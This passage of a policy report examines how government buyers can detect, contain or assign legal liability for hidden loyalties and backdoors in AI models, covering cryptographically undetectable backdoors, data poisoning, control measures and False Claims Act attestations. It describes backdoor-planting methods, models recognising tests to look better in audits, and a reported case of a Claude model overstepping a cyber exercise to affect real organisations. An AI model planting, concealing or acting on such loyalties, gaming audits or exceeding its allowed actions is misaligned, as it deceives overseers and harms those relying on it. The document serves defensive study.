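Here x is the input, training sets the w values, and the g and b values are random. A dishonest trainer draws the g values from a subtly different distribution, so that adding a secret key to x shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This reverses the sign of every term, and therefore the decision. Telling the doctored values from properly drawn ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Much quantum-resistant cryptography is based on the same problems.

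A dishonest trainer can follow the declared algorithm on the declared data and tamper only with the random numbers. An auditor who accepted those numbers and replayed the training run would get a perfect match. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the randomness, or that several parties generate it together. Choi and colleagues' protocol, which derives the random seed from a hash of the dataset, should also prevent this tampering.

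#### What the proofs leave open for language models

The proofs show that no practical method can catch every backdoor, though methods may still catch some. The white-box proofs apply to networks with one hidden layer whose random weights never change, whereas training changes the weights throughout a language model. The paper leaves open whether such a backdoor could survive that training.

Many loyalties probably can't have this kind of protection. An undetectable backdoor must almost never change the model's answers to ordinary inputs, so someone with the key has to supply the trigger. But a model that understates one army's strength in every assessment does change its answers to ordinary questions. Cryptography doesn't stop auditors from detecting that slant, though they might not ask those questions or might not notice it.

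Later work has extended the threat to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) recounts that in 2024 Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic checks into a transformer's weights, aiming to prevent even someone who has the weights from triggering the backdoor. Building such a backdoor requires control of the weights, which an insider or a vendor's leaders might have but an outsider who plants web pages doesn't.

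Kaneko's result is more reassuring about poisoning. An attacker who poisons the data supplies examples with and without the trigger, and training has to learn the difference from them. Anyone with as many labelled examples can run the same process and learn the same rule. Poisoning therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn, so any rule it does plant has no cryptographic protection.

Kaneko tested four models with 7–9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger was a high number in one secret position, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and a defender with the same number of examples reached 85–93%. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sides did no better than guessing.

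The theorem covers poisoning that works through the labels, but not training inputs specially crafted around a secret key. It also assumes the auditor has the labelled examples, which are usually unavailable before purchase. It would be more useful after an incident, when an agency's logs might contain enough examples to work out what triggered the model.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

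If an audit can miss a backdoor, a buyer might try to disable any that remain. One defence that Goldwasser and colleagues analysed adds a little random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each, and averages the results. The noise masks a signal in the last digits of a loan amount. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a bigger change, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

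Another defence is to train the model a little more in the hope of disrupting the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this can fail completely. A dishonest trainer can rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers as before but the standard training method no longer changes its weights. Kaneko also describes a 2025 "oblivious" defence, by Goldwasser and others, that removes backdoors without detecting them and suits cases where nobody has examples of the trigger.

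It is unclear how much of this carries over to secret loyalties. Rewording every request before it reaches a language model might well destroy a trigger phrase, but it wouldn't remove the subject of the request or the identity of the user, either of which can trigger a loyalty.

### Models that recognise tests

A detection rate from trials is a good guide only if the audited model behaves as it would in real use. Recent models often recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic checked for this in its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, using tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test in a way that affected a real choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models.

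Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, which is cheema's main complaint. Without an estimate, a buyer can't tell whether the audit made the model look better or worse than it is, or by how much. The *Risk Report* does list as a limitation that the model may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

It can be hard to tell whether a model behaves well in a test because of its training or because it recognises the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a cybersecurity exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether improved training or test recognition explains this,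 according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

An attacker can get much the same benefit even if the model can't recognise tests. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor with two triggers, such as signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular agency or company. A vendor's testers might often supply the first trigger but have no reason to supply the second.

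Auditors can reduce both problems by using real requests from the agency's work, with its file names and tools. The trials that measure the detection rate should also use models with planted loyalties that are good at recognising tests. A rate measured on a small model that can't tell a test from a normal conversation is probably too optimistic for a frontier model.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

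METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments that its models are safe. These reviews mainly concern unintended misalignment, but outside reviewers checking for a secret loyalty would face many of the same difficulties.

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which reviews Anthropic's case that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

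Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. But they reached this view mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it would seem to a government buyer with only the public version, because they had seen examples that the company left out of it.

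Relying on limited capability makes sense when the worry is that a model will take over a company's systems. A takeover requires long, complicated and covert work, so a model that can't do it is safe in this respect whatever its goals. But the argument gets weaker with each more capable release, and it offers little assurance against narrow loyalties, which don't require a very capable model.

Reviewers' access has varied. When METR (2026) reviewed Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in the year, it saw passages missing from the public report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered a different subject, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had high access to evidence and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them, saying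 it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points that mattered most.

Even with more access, reviewers would have no agreed standard to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the companies' alignment benchmarks. A clean review therefore partly reflects what some well-informed people believe, and a buyer should ask what detection rate, if any, supports it.

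### Buying a model that nobody can clear

An agency that can't rule out a hidden loyalty can still limit the damage such a loyalty would do. Banerjee and Aarne call part of this approach AI control, in which the agency accepts that it may never be certain and monitors the model in use to block malicious behaviour.

The agency can also buy from several independent vendors and compare their models' work. Suppose two models have each passed a weak audit and each still has a 0.90% chance of being loyal to someone. If the chances are independent, both are loyal in about 1 case in 12,000, and even then they may serve different principals. But the chance that at least one is loyal rises to about 1.8%, so buying from a second vendor helps only if the agency uses one model to check the other. Giving each office a different model raises the chance that the agency has a loyal model somewhere without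 improving its chance of noticing.

The vendors may also be less independent than they look. Several companies could collect the same poisoned code repository, as DeepSeek collected the text that Pliny the Liberator planted. They could also use the same data contractor, train on text from the same model or rely on the same auditing tool. Even a 0.1% chance that a shared source gave both models the same loyalty would be about 12 times the chance of both being loyal by coincidence. The agency should ask each vendor what it shares with the others, and check that differently named products don't run on the same underlying model.

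Comparing models works best where their disagreements are easy to investigate. If one model finds a flaw in a program another model wrote, an engineer can examine the flaw. But when two models give different estimates of an army's strength, the agency knows the difference needs explaining without knowing which model is wrong.

The other precaution is to limit what an uncleared model may decide. It can draft a contract award but not approve it, or propose a change to a program but not install it. A person or an independent system must check the result before anything irreversible happens. This protects fairly well against a single bad act, but less well against slanted advice, because an official who sees only the model's summary may approve the decision the model's hidden principal wanted. For important judgements, someone should therefore read the original documents and reach a view before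 reading what the model wrote.

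## Are models on government servers easier to audit than models served by a vendor?

Moving a model onto government servers makes it easier to audit only if the auditors can also inspect its weights. A vendor can install a closed model inside a government network and still block access to the weights. An agency that downloads an open-weight model can inspect all of its weights, but usually can't see the training data.

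### Four ways to host a model

The table compares four arrangements. An enclave is an isolated part of a network that the government controls.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | White-box tests | Who can change the model | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open model on government servers | Anyone, including the agency | Yes | The agency, for its own copy | Public |
| Open-weight model on government servers | Anyone, including the agency | Yes | The agency, for its own copy | Hidden, though the developer may describe them |
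| Closed model in a government enclave | The vendor, with a copy in the enclave | Only if the contract allows them | The vendor writes updates, and the agency can control when to install them | Hidden unless the contract gives access |
| Closed model through the vendor's interface | The vendor | Only by the vendor or auditors it admits | The vendor, within the limits of the contract | Hidden unless the contract gives access |

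An enclave gives an agency some protection even when the weights stay sealed. The agency can refuse automatic updates and keep its test questions from the vendor. If the enclave has no outside connection, a disloyal model can't send secrets to its principal, though it can still give slanted advice. The agency can also hash the encrypted file to check that it hasn't changed, but someone still has to confirm that the file contains the model the auditors tested.

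An agency that uses the vendor's interface has to rely on hardware attestation, if the vendor offers it, or on substitution tests, which can miss a change of model that affects few requests.

### The case for public weights

An agency that downloads a model has a copy that the developer can't alter or retire. The agency gets the main benefit of weight escrow without an escrow agent, but it doesn't get the training records that a good escrow deposit would include.

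The agency can also test the model as much as its computers allow. A vendor would probably notice a customer sending the roughly 200,000 questions that a broad search for a principal might take, and a dishonest vendor could learn from them. When the model runs on the agency's own servers, nobody outside sees the questions. Auditors can also read the model's activations, write the opening words of its answers or train it further, all without asking permission.

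Universities, rival companies and foreign governments can all examine the same open-weight model. If one of them finds a trigger, the others can compare hashes to confirm that they have the same file, then test the trigger on their own copies. In July 2026, more than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter defending open-weight models. As Will reported, the letter warned that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. That is true, but people haven't necessarily examined an open-weight model closely just because it is popular. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, and most people who downloaded them presumably wanted to use them, not search them for hidden loyalties.

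Public weights help most when the developer's own leaders plant the hidden loyalty. If the agency runs the same file it audited, leaders can't show auditors one model and give the government another. They could still test the model against every known auditing tool before publishing it. But they can't withdraw the evidence once the weights are public, which might deter some of them.

### The case against

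Anyone can alter an open-weight model and publish the result under a similar name. Some people do this to remove refusals, and an agency frustrated by refusals might want such a version. Whoever made it could have added a backdoor at the same time. An agency can detect altered copies by checking the developer's signature or published hash, but it often wants a version that someone has adapted to its work. It should then get both the original and the adapted model, so auditors can look for what changed.

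A harder problem is that the training data usually stay hidden. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

A developer's description of its training data is a poor substitute for the data itself. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek's statement that it trained one base model only on web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding text written by AI. However, DeepSeek also found that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Someone who downloads the weights can't tell which pages those were, or what else the web crawl picked up.

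Training changes a model's weights, but the weights don't include a list of the training examples. An open-weight release therefore leaves out the training data, which was the most effective evidence for detecting the narrow loyalty that Lamerton and Roger studied.

A fully open model removes this obstacle. Mozilla cites a national model that a Swiss public consortium released with its weights, data and training code. Auditors can search the data for anything suspicious, but reproducing a fully open model does more to confirm how it was trained than to show that its data were harmless.

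### What CAISI did with downloaded weights

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. Its evaluations of Chinese models show how a government tester has used public weights.

CAISI published its first results on DeepSeek in September 2025, after testing three of the company's models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using the vendor's service. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main findings:

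- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.
- With a common trick for getting around safety rules, that model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

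In December 2025 CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only about 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Testers could find this open bias by asking, but it depended heavily on the language they used, and a team that tested only in English would have missed most of it.

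For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran it on its own cloud servers. It chose a compressed version because the developer appeared to serve that version to customers. It then reproduced the developer's scores on two benchmarks to check that it had configured the model correctly. In CAISI's tests, none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, but the model never refused to help develop software exploits. CAISI warned that results could differ on the developer's own service, so an agency using that service couldn't assume these findings applied.

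The testers had less freedom with Moonshot's Kimi K3. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute ran only a selection of cybersecurity tests because of how the model was hosted, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They published the results on 23 July 2026, days before the weights were due for release.

CAISI's published evaluations of these models measured ability, resistance to attack, safeguards and political bias, all by giving the models questions or tasks. They include no search for hidden objectives and no use of probes or trigger scanners, which CAISI could have tried because it had the weights on its own servers. A good result in these evaluations is therefore almost no evidence against a narrow loyalty.

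An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, proposes that the government work with American developers on testing standards for both backdoors and ideological alignment with an adversary, and calls both measurable. The Kimi results support that claim for open political bias, but it seems too optimistic for backdoors, because a standard could cover only the kinds that known methods detect.

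### Open models under the GSA clause

GSA's October 2026 clause distinguishes open-weight models from fully open ones by how much the public can inspect. As summarised in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it defines an open-weight model in the usual way, as one whose weights are public. A fully open model must also have a public architecture, public code for training, validation, data processing and running the model, and public datasets for training, validation and testing.

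A prime contractor doesn't have to pass down the terms on origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control to subcontractors for fully open models or ordinary open-source software components. Will reported that open-weight models don't get the same exception.

The likely reason is that rules about foreign control make up for missing information. If a model's data and code are public, auditors can inspect them wherever the developer is based. If only the weights are public, the buyer has to trust the developer about the data and code, so it matters who controls the developer. This reasoning makes sense, but neither public data nor an American developer rules out a hidden loyalty.

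The exception also makes little difference to developers who never handle government data, because the clause's duties don't flow down to them even without it. It mainly affects companies that host or adapt the model for an agency.

GSA reached this position after objections from industry. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026) argued in the spring that the first draft's ban on foreign components was impractical, because even American companies use overseas developers, foreign data and international open-source software. Nvidia complained that the June draft put duties on open-model publishers that couldn't meet them and might never receive government data, which would exclude their models from federal contracts. ACT (2026), a technology trade group, asked for an exemption for open-source and open-weight developers that don't host services.

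Palantir, which provides a platform for other companies' models, objected to being held responsible for models it doesn't control. It called the idea "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption" and urged GSA to withdraw the rule.

Each company's point is reasonable, but if GSA accepted them all, neither the publisher nor the platform would be responsible for what an open-weight model had learned. An agency could avoid this by requiring the contractor that selects the model to pay for an independent audit. Because the weights are public, the contractor can arrange one even if it has no influence over the developer.

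### The price in capability

Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

| Open-weight model | Score | Closed model that had reached it | How much earlier |
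|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days, or about three months |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American model | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days, or about six months |

The six-month figure is usually more relevant for an American agency because federal rules favour American systems. The gap to the laboratories' private models may be larger because, as Raschka notes, the laboratories may have reached these scores before releasing the models.

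Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in the spring, although the lag was about two months on the benchmarks its developer chose. Some of CAISI's tests were not public, which makes them harder to train for. The three-month figure for Kimi may therefore slightly understate its lag.

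An audit adds to the delay. If auditors spent three months on Ergo, it would be nearly nine months behind the frontier when the agency started using it. A new closed model audited for as long would be about three months behind. Hardware can also widen the gap. Mozilla found that the best model an organisation could run on one server scored ten points below the top score on a widely used index, and the best on a single GPU scored 23 points below.

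Six months probably matters little for summarising correspondence but may matter a great deal in cybersecurity. When tested, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

Raschka's figures are for models with public weights. Fully open models are probably further behind, since none of the leading releases that Mozilla examined met the standard for disclosing data.

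### Closed models on classified networks

The Pentagon has mostly chosen capability. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in May that eight companies had signed agreements to deploy AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some of these host other companies' models, so the list doesn't show which models the military uses. WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) noted that officials had not specified which would run on those networks first.

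In September, the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's Claude from classified systems after Anthropic insisted on limits on its use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, who said that about 90% of the work had moved to other vendors. He said the Maven battlefield system had switched months earlier, and he named ChatGPT and Grok as models its users had tried. Replacing a vendor that quickly would help if auditors found a hidden loyalty, but it leaves little time to audit the replacement.

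Public accounts don't make clear whether the government can inspect the weights of any of these models. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, including one contract that covers OpenAI's deployment on classified networks. The redactions make it hard for outsiders to learn what testing rights the government bought.

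Ordinary users have much less access. An official told Vincent that GenAI.mil, the portal for unclassified work, had no programming interface and that staff couldn't build agents on it. Without one, an office that wanted to run thousands of test questions would have to type them in by hand, unless the department gave its testers another way to submit them.

The military may also be using different model versions from those the public can test. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a contract document in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that it had rejected this wording and that the signed contract didn't contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation.

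A custom version of a model needs its own audit because the extra training gives an insider another chance to plant a loyalty, which outsiders testing the public model would never encounter. The contract should give auditors white-box access to the model from before and after that training. The vendor could provide this access inside the enclave without letting the weights leave it.

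## What do vendor attestations and the False Claims Act add?

A vendor that keeps its weights and training data closed can still sign a statement about them, called a vendor attestation. The attestation gives auditors nothing new to examine, but the vendor may have to pay if it lies. In the United States, this liability comes mainly from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from anyone who knowingly bills it falsely.

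### What counts as a false claim

Congress passed the Act in 1863 to stop contractors from cheating the government during the Civil War. The current version, in the U.S. Code's *§ 3729. False claims*, covers anyone who knowingly presents a false claim for payment or causes someone else to present one. An invoice is a claim, and so is a subcontractor's bill to a prime contractor if federal money pays for government work. Liability for causing a false claim is useful for AI because developers often sell through resellers. A developer that never handles government data may have no duties under GSA's clause, but if it gave a reseller a false statement about its model, it could still be liable for the reseller's invoices.

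A claim can be false because of what it leaves out. *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016) concerned a teenager who died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic. The clinic had billed Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, for specific kinds of therapy without mentioning that few of its staff had licences. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a bill can be fraudulent if it makes specific statements about a service and omits violations that make those statements misleading. By the same reasoning, a vendor that billed for "objective intelligence analysis" might be liable if it secretly trained the model to understate one army's strength, even if it never signed a promise about hidden objectives.

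The falsehood must also be material, meaning it could naturally influence the decision to pay. The Supreme Court called this test demanding. An agency can't make a term material just by labelling it a condition of payment, and minor breaches don't count. If the government knows about a breach and still pays in full, that is very strong evidence that the breach wasn't material. A secret loyalty would probably meet the test, since few agencies would knowingly pay for one. Missing training logs are less certain to meet it. If an agency learns that a vendor's logs have gaps and keeps paying, the vendor can cite those payments in its defence.

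Finally, the vendor must have known that the claim was false. The Act counts actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowing, and doesn't require proof of specific intent to defraud. *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023) involved pharmacies that reported their full retail prices to public insurers as "usual and customary" while offering customers discounts. Lower courts had excused them because a reasonable person could have read the phrase their way. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that knowledge depends on what the company itself believed when it submitted the claim. So a vendor whose managers believed that its model had an undisclosed objective couldn't escape liability by arguing that "undisclosed objective" is a vague term.

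### What a lie could cost

If an agency pays $20 million for a model with a secret loyalty, and a court finds that the model was worth nothing to the government, the vendor owes triple damages, or $60 million, plus a penalty for each false claim. The statute sets the penalty at $5,000 to $10,000 before inflation adjustments, which have nearly tripled it. For 24 monthly invoices, the penalties would total less than $1 million.

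A private person who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf in a qui tam suit. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance § 3730*, the whistleblower files the complaint under seal, so the vendor doesn't see it while the Justice Department decides whether to take over the case. If the department takes over and wins, the whistleblower receives 15–25% of the proceeds, or $9–15 million of the $60 million. If the whistleblower wins without the department, the share is 25–30%, or $15–18 million.

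These sums would be smaller if the model did useful work. If a court valued the compromised model at 70% of its price, the government's loss would be $6 million. Triple damages would be $18 million, and a whistleblower would receive $2.7–4.5 million if the government joined the case.

Whether triple damages deter a vendor depends on its chance of getting caught. If that chance is q, a vendor that lies to win a $20 million contract can expect to pay $60 million × q, so lying is profitable whenever q is below one in three. This leaves out the cost of supplying the model and other consequences, such as losing future contracts. But in several of the experiments described earlier, auditors found the planted behaviour less than a third of the time. A leader who wants influence over a government also stands to gain more than the price of one contract.

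Honest vendors have a reason to report problems quickly. A court may reduce triple damages to double if the vendor tells investigators everything it knows within 30 days of learning about the violation and cooperates fully. It must report before any case has begun and before it knows of an investigation. In the example, reporting could save the vendor $20 million.

### The cybersecurity settlements

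The government uses the False Claims Act heavily. Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026) reports that in fiscal year 2025 settlements and judgments exceeded $6.8 billion and whistleblowers filed 1,297 suits, both records. Cybersecurity cases account for only a small part of the money, but they are the closest precedent for promises about AI, because the contractor certifies something about its systems that the buyer can't easily see.

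| Organisation | Settlement | What the government or whistleblower alleged | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, 2019 | $8.6 million | Sold video surveillance software with known security flaws | Suit by a worker at a Danish partner company |
| Penn State, 2024 | $1.25 million | Lacked required security controls on 15 defence and NASA contracts | Suit by a former chief information officer of its research laboratory |
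| MORSECORP, 2025 | $4.6 million | Reported a security score of 104, and took nearly a year to correct it after a consultant found −142 | Whistleblower suit |
| Raytheon, 2025 | $8.4 million | Used an internal system without required controls for work on 29 defence contracts | Suit by a former director of engineering |
| Illumina, 2025 | $9.8 million | Sold gene-sequencing systems with software flaws while claiming to meet security standards | Suit by a former director |
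| Georgia Tech, 2025 | $875,000 | Ran a research laboratory without antivirus software and reported a false security score | Suit by two former members of its cybersecurity team |
| LOGZONE, 2026 | $507,144 | Lacked required controls on two Navy contracts | Government assessment |

All of these cases settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the government rarely joins and litigates such cases, leaving judges few chances to test its theories.

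None of the settlements required proof that anyone had broken into a system. As Hogan Lovells explains, the Justice Department bases these cases on the contract and argues that it doesn't need to show a security breach, because the government paid for security it didn't get. By the same reasoning, an agency wouldn't have to wait for a disloyal AI model to do damage. It would still have to prove that the loyalty existed, which is much harder than proving that a laboratory had no antivirus software.

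The LOGZONE case is unusual because government assessors found the problem. According to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act*, they scored the company's security at −170, on a scale from −203 to 110. They could score it because the contracts incorporated a published list of controls, but auditors have no comparable list for hidden objectives.

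Enforcement can also reach subcontractors. In December 2025 Swiss Automation, which makes machine parts, agreed to pay $421,234 for failing to protect technical drawings. That case also began with a whistleblower. ComplexDiscovery's *The DOJ’s Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples* describes the settlement as the first of its kind with a defence subcontractor.

The Cisco and Illumina cases are the most similar to a secret loyalty, because the alleged defect was in the product itself. The Cisco case also shows how slow the process can be. The whistleblower reported the flaws to the company in 2008 and sued in 2011, and the case settled in 2019. An agency that relied on the Act alone could use a disloyal model for most of a decade.

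### Promising that a model has no hidden objective

*Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (Fina and Suzor, 2025) puts the potential value of federal AI contracts at $4.6 billion in fiscal year 2023, up from about $356 million a year earlier. It is unclear whether anyone has yet used the False Claims Act against an AI vendor over claims about its model.

In a related case under Texas consumer law, the state's attorney general settled in 2024 with Pieces Technologies, which had advertised that its medical summarising software had a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but because it had published a number, the state had a specific claim to challenge.

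Suppose a vendor promises in a contract that "The model contains no undisclosed objective." If an outsider has poisoned the training data, the promise is false but the vendor believes it, so the vendor probably isn't liable under the False Claims Act. It might be liable if it saw signs of tampering and chose not to investigate, which the Supreme Court would call deliberate ignorance.

If an employee planted the loyalty, the company's liability is doubtful. Courts often treat an employee's knowledge as the company's, but they may make an exception for someone working against the company. The employee could be personally liable for causing the false claims, though a recruited spy may have left the country. Once managers learn about the tampering, they can no longer send invoices as if the promise were true.

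If a company's leaders ordered the hidden loyalty, they knew the attestation was false, so the company is clearly exposed to liability under the False Claims Act if someone can prove it. Attestations are therefore most useful in this case, where most of the technical measures are weakest.

A careful vendor might refuse to sign such a promise, since no audit can rule out every hidden objective. Its lawyers would probably add "to the best of our knowledge", which is fair but could let the vendor sign without asking anyone. The contract should therefore name the people who must make inquiries and sign their own statements, such as the heads of pretraining, post-training and security. A chief executive who wanted to hide a loyalty would then have to deceive those people or persuade them to lie.

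Narrower promises are easier to check, but a model with a secret loyalty could satisfy all of them.

| Promise | How an auditor could check it | How it could be true of a disloyal model |
|---|---|---|
| We logged every dataset used in post-training | Compare the log with the stored data and replay parts of the training | The log includes the planted data, which looks harmless |
| No one person could change the weights alone | Inspect the access records and attempt a change | Two people cooperated, or the loyalty came from the training data |
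| We ran these tests on the weights with this hash and got these results | Rerun the tests | The tests missed the loyalty |

It makes sense to require both broad and narrow promises. The broad promise exposes leaders to liability if they know about a loyalty, while a false narrow promise can lead to a case even if nobody finds the loyalty. If a vendor claimed to have logged all its post-training data but secretly left out one dataset, investigators would only have to prove the omission and that it mattered to the government's decision to pay. MORSECORP's settlement worked this way, because the government could compare the score the company had reported with the one the company's own consultant had found.

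The government or a whistleblower generally has to sue within six years of a violation, or in some circumstances up to ten. An agency that holds weights and training records in escrow should therefore keep them for at least ten years.

### Would a reward bring someone forward?

Most of the whistleblowers in the cybersecurity cases saw the problems during their ordinary work. But a secret loyalty might be known only to the few people who helped create it.

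The whistleblower reward is less attractive to people who took part in the fraud. A court can reduce the reward for anyone who planned and initiated it, and a whistleblower convicted of a crime for their part in it gets nothing. An engineer who reluctantly followed orders might still receive the full reward, but couldn't be sure of this when deciding whether to speak. Someone working for a foreign intelligence service would have even less reason to come forward.

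Whistleblower rewards may also be too small to persuade senior staff to come forward. Penn State's whistleblower received $250,000 and Illumina's received $1.9 million. Even the $9–15 million in the example might not tempt a researcher whose shares in an AI company are worth more and could collapse in a scandal. That amount would matter much more to a data contractor or a junior engineer without shares.

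Under the law, an employee whose company retaliates can get their job back, with double back pay and compensation for other losses, but they have to sue and may not win. In November 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a retaliation claim by Brook Jackson, who had worked for a company running trials of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine.

Narrow promises make whistleblowing more likely because more people can recognise that they are false. A database administrator who maintains the training logs may notice that a dataset is missing without knowing what it contained. The administrator wasn't part of the plot, so they have less to fear from reporting it and seem more likely to do so than someone who helped to design the loyalty.

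This advantage could disappear as AI agents take over more of the work, because fewer people would be left who could claim a reward.

### When officials benefit from the loyalty

The government can end a whistleblower's suit even if the whistleblower objects. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources, Inc.* (2023), a doctor accused a company of helping hospitals overcharge Medicare. The Justice Department at first declined to join the case, which spent years in pretrial investigation. The department then decided that the case cost more than it was worth and asked for it to be dismissed. The Supreme Court held that the government can do this as long as it has joined the case at some point, and that judges should grant the request in all but the most exceptional circumstances.

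Jackson's main case shows how broad the government's reasons for dismissal can be. She had challenged the scientific integrity of Pfizer's trials. The government argued that her claims lacked merit, would be burdensome to litigate and conflicted with federal health policy. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in *United States of America, ex rel, Brook Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett, 2026).

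If a vendor had built a loyalty to senior officials into a model, the officials' administration could similarly argue that the suit threatened national security or interfered with defence policy. The whistleblower would be entitled to a hearing, and proof of corruption might be one of the exceptional circumstances. But the evidence could be classified, and the judge might never see enough of it.

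A whistleblower also can't use the Act to sue a senior executive branch official over information the government already had, and members of the armed forces can't use it to sue one another over acts arising from their service. A vendor might argue in its defence that the loyalty wasn't material, because an official knew about it and approved payment anyway. A court could reject that argument if the official was part of the scheme.

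Officials could also abuse the law in the opposite direction. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the current administration's efforts to use the Act for policy and political goals. An official who disliked a vendor's limits on military use might call those limits a hidden objective and threaten to sue for triple damages. This is a good reason to define the broad promise so that it covers concealed service to a particular person, company or state but not policies the vendor has published.

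### The constitutional challenge

Whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act face a constitutional challenge. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled in the Zafirov case that they violate the Appointments Clause, the Constitution's rule for appointing federal officers. The judge reasoned that a whistleblower who sues on behalf of the United States exercises an officer's power without being properly appointed.

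An appeals court reversed that ruling on 1 September 2026. But Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) explains that the court left the judge to decide two other questions, about the clauses that give the president executive power and require the president to see that the laws are faithfully carried out. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* notes that similar challenges were pending in two other appeals courts.

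The Supreme Court may eventually have to decide whether whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act are constitutional. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) notes that three justices expressed doubts in the Polansky case, though most trial judges have since rejected the challenges.

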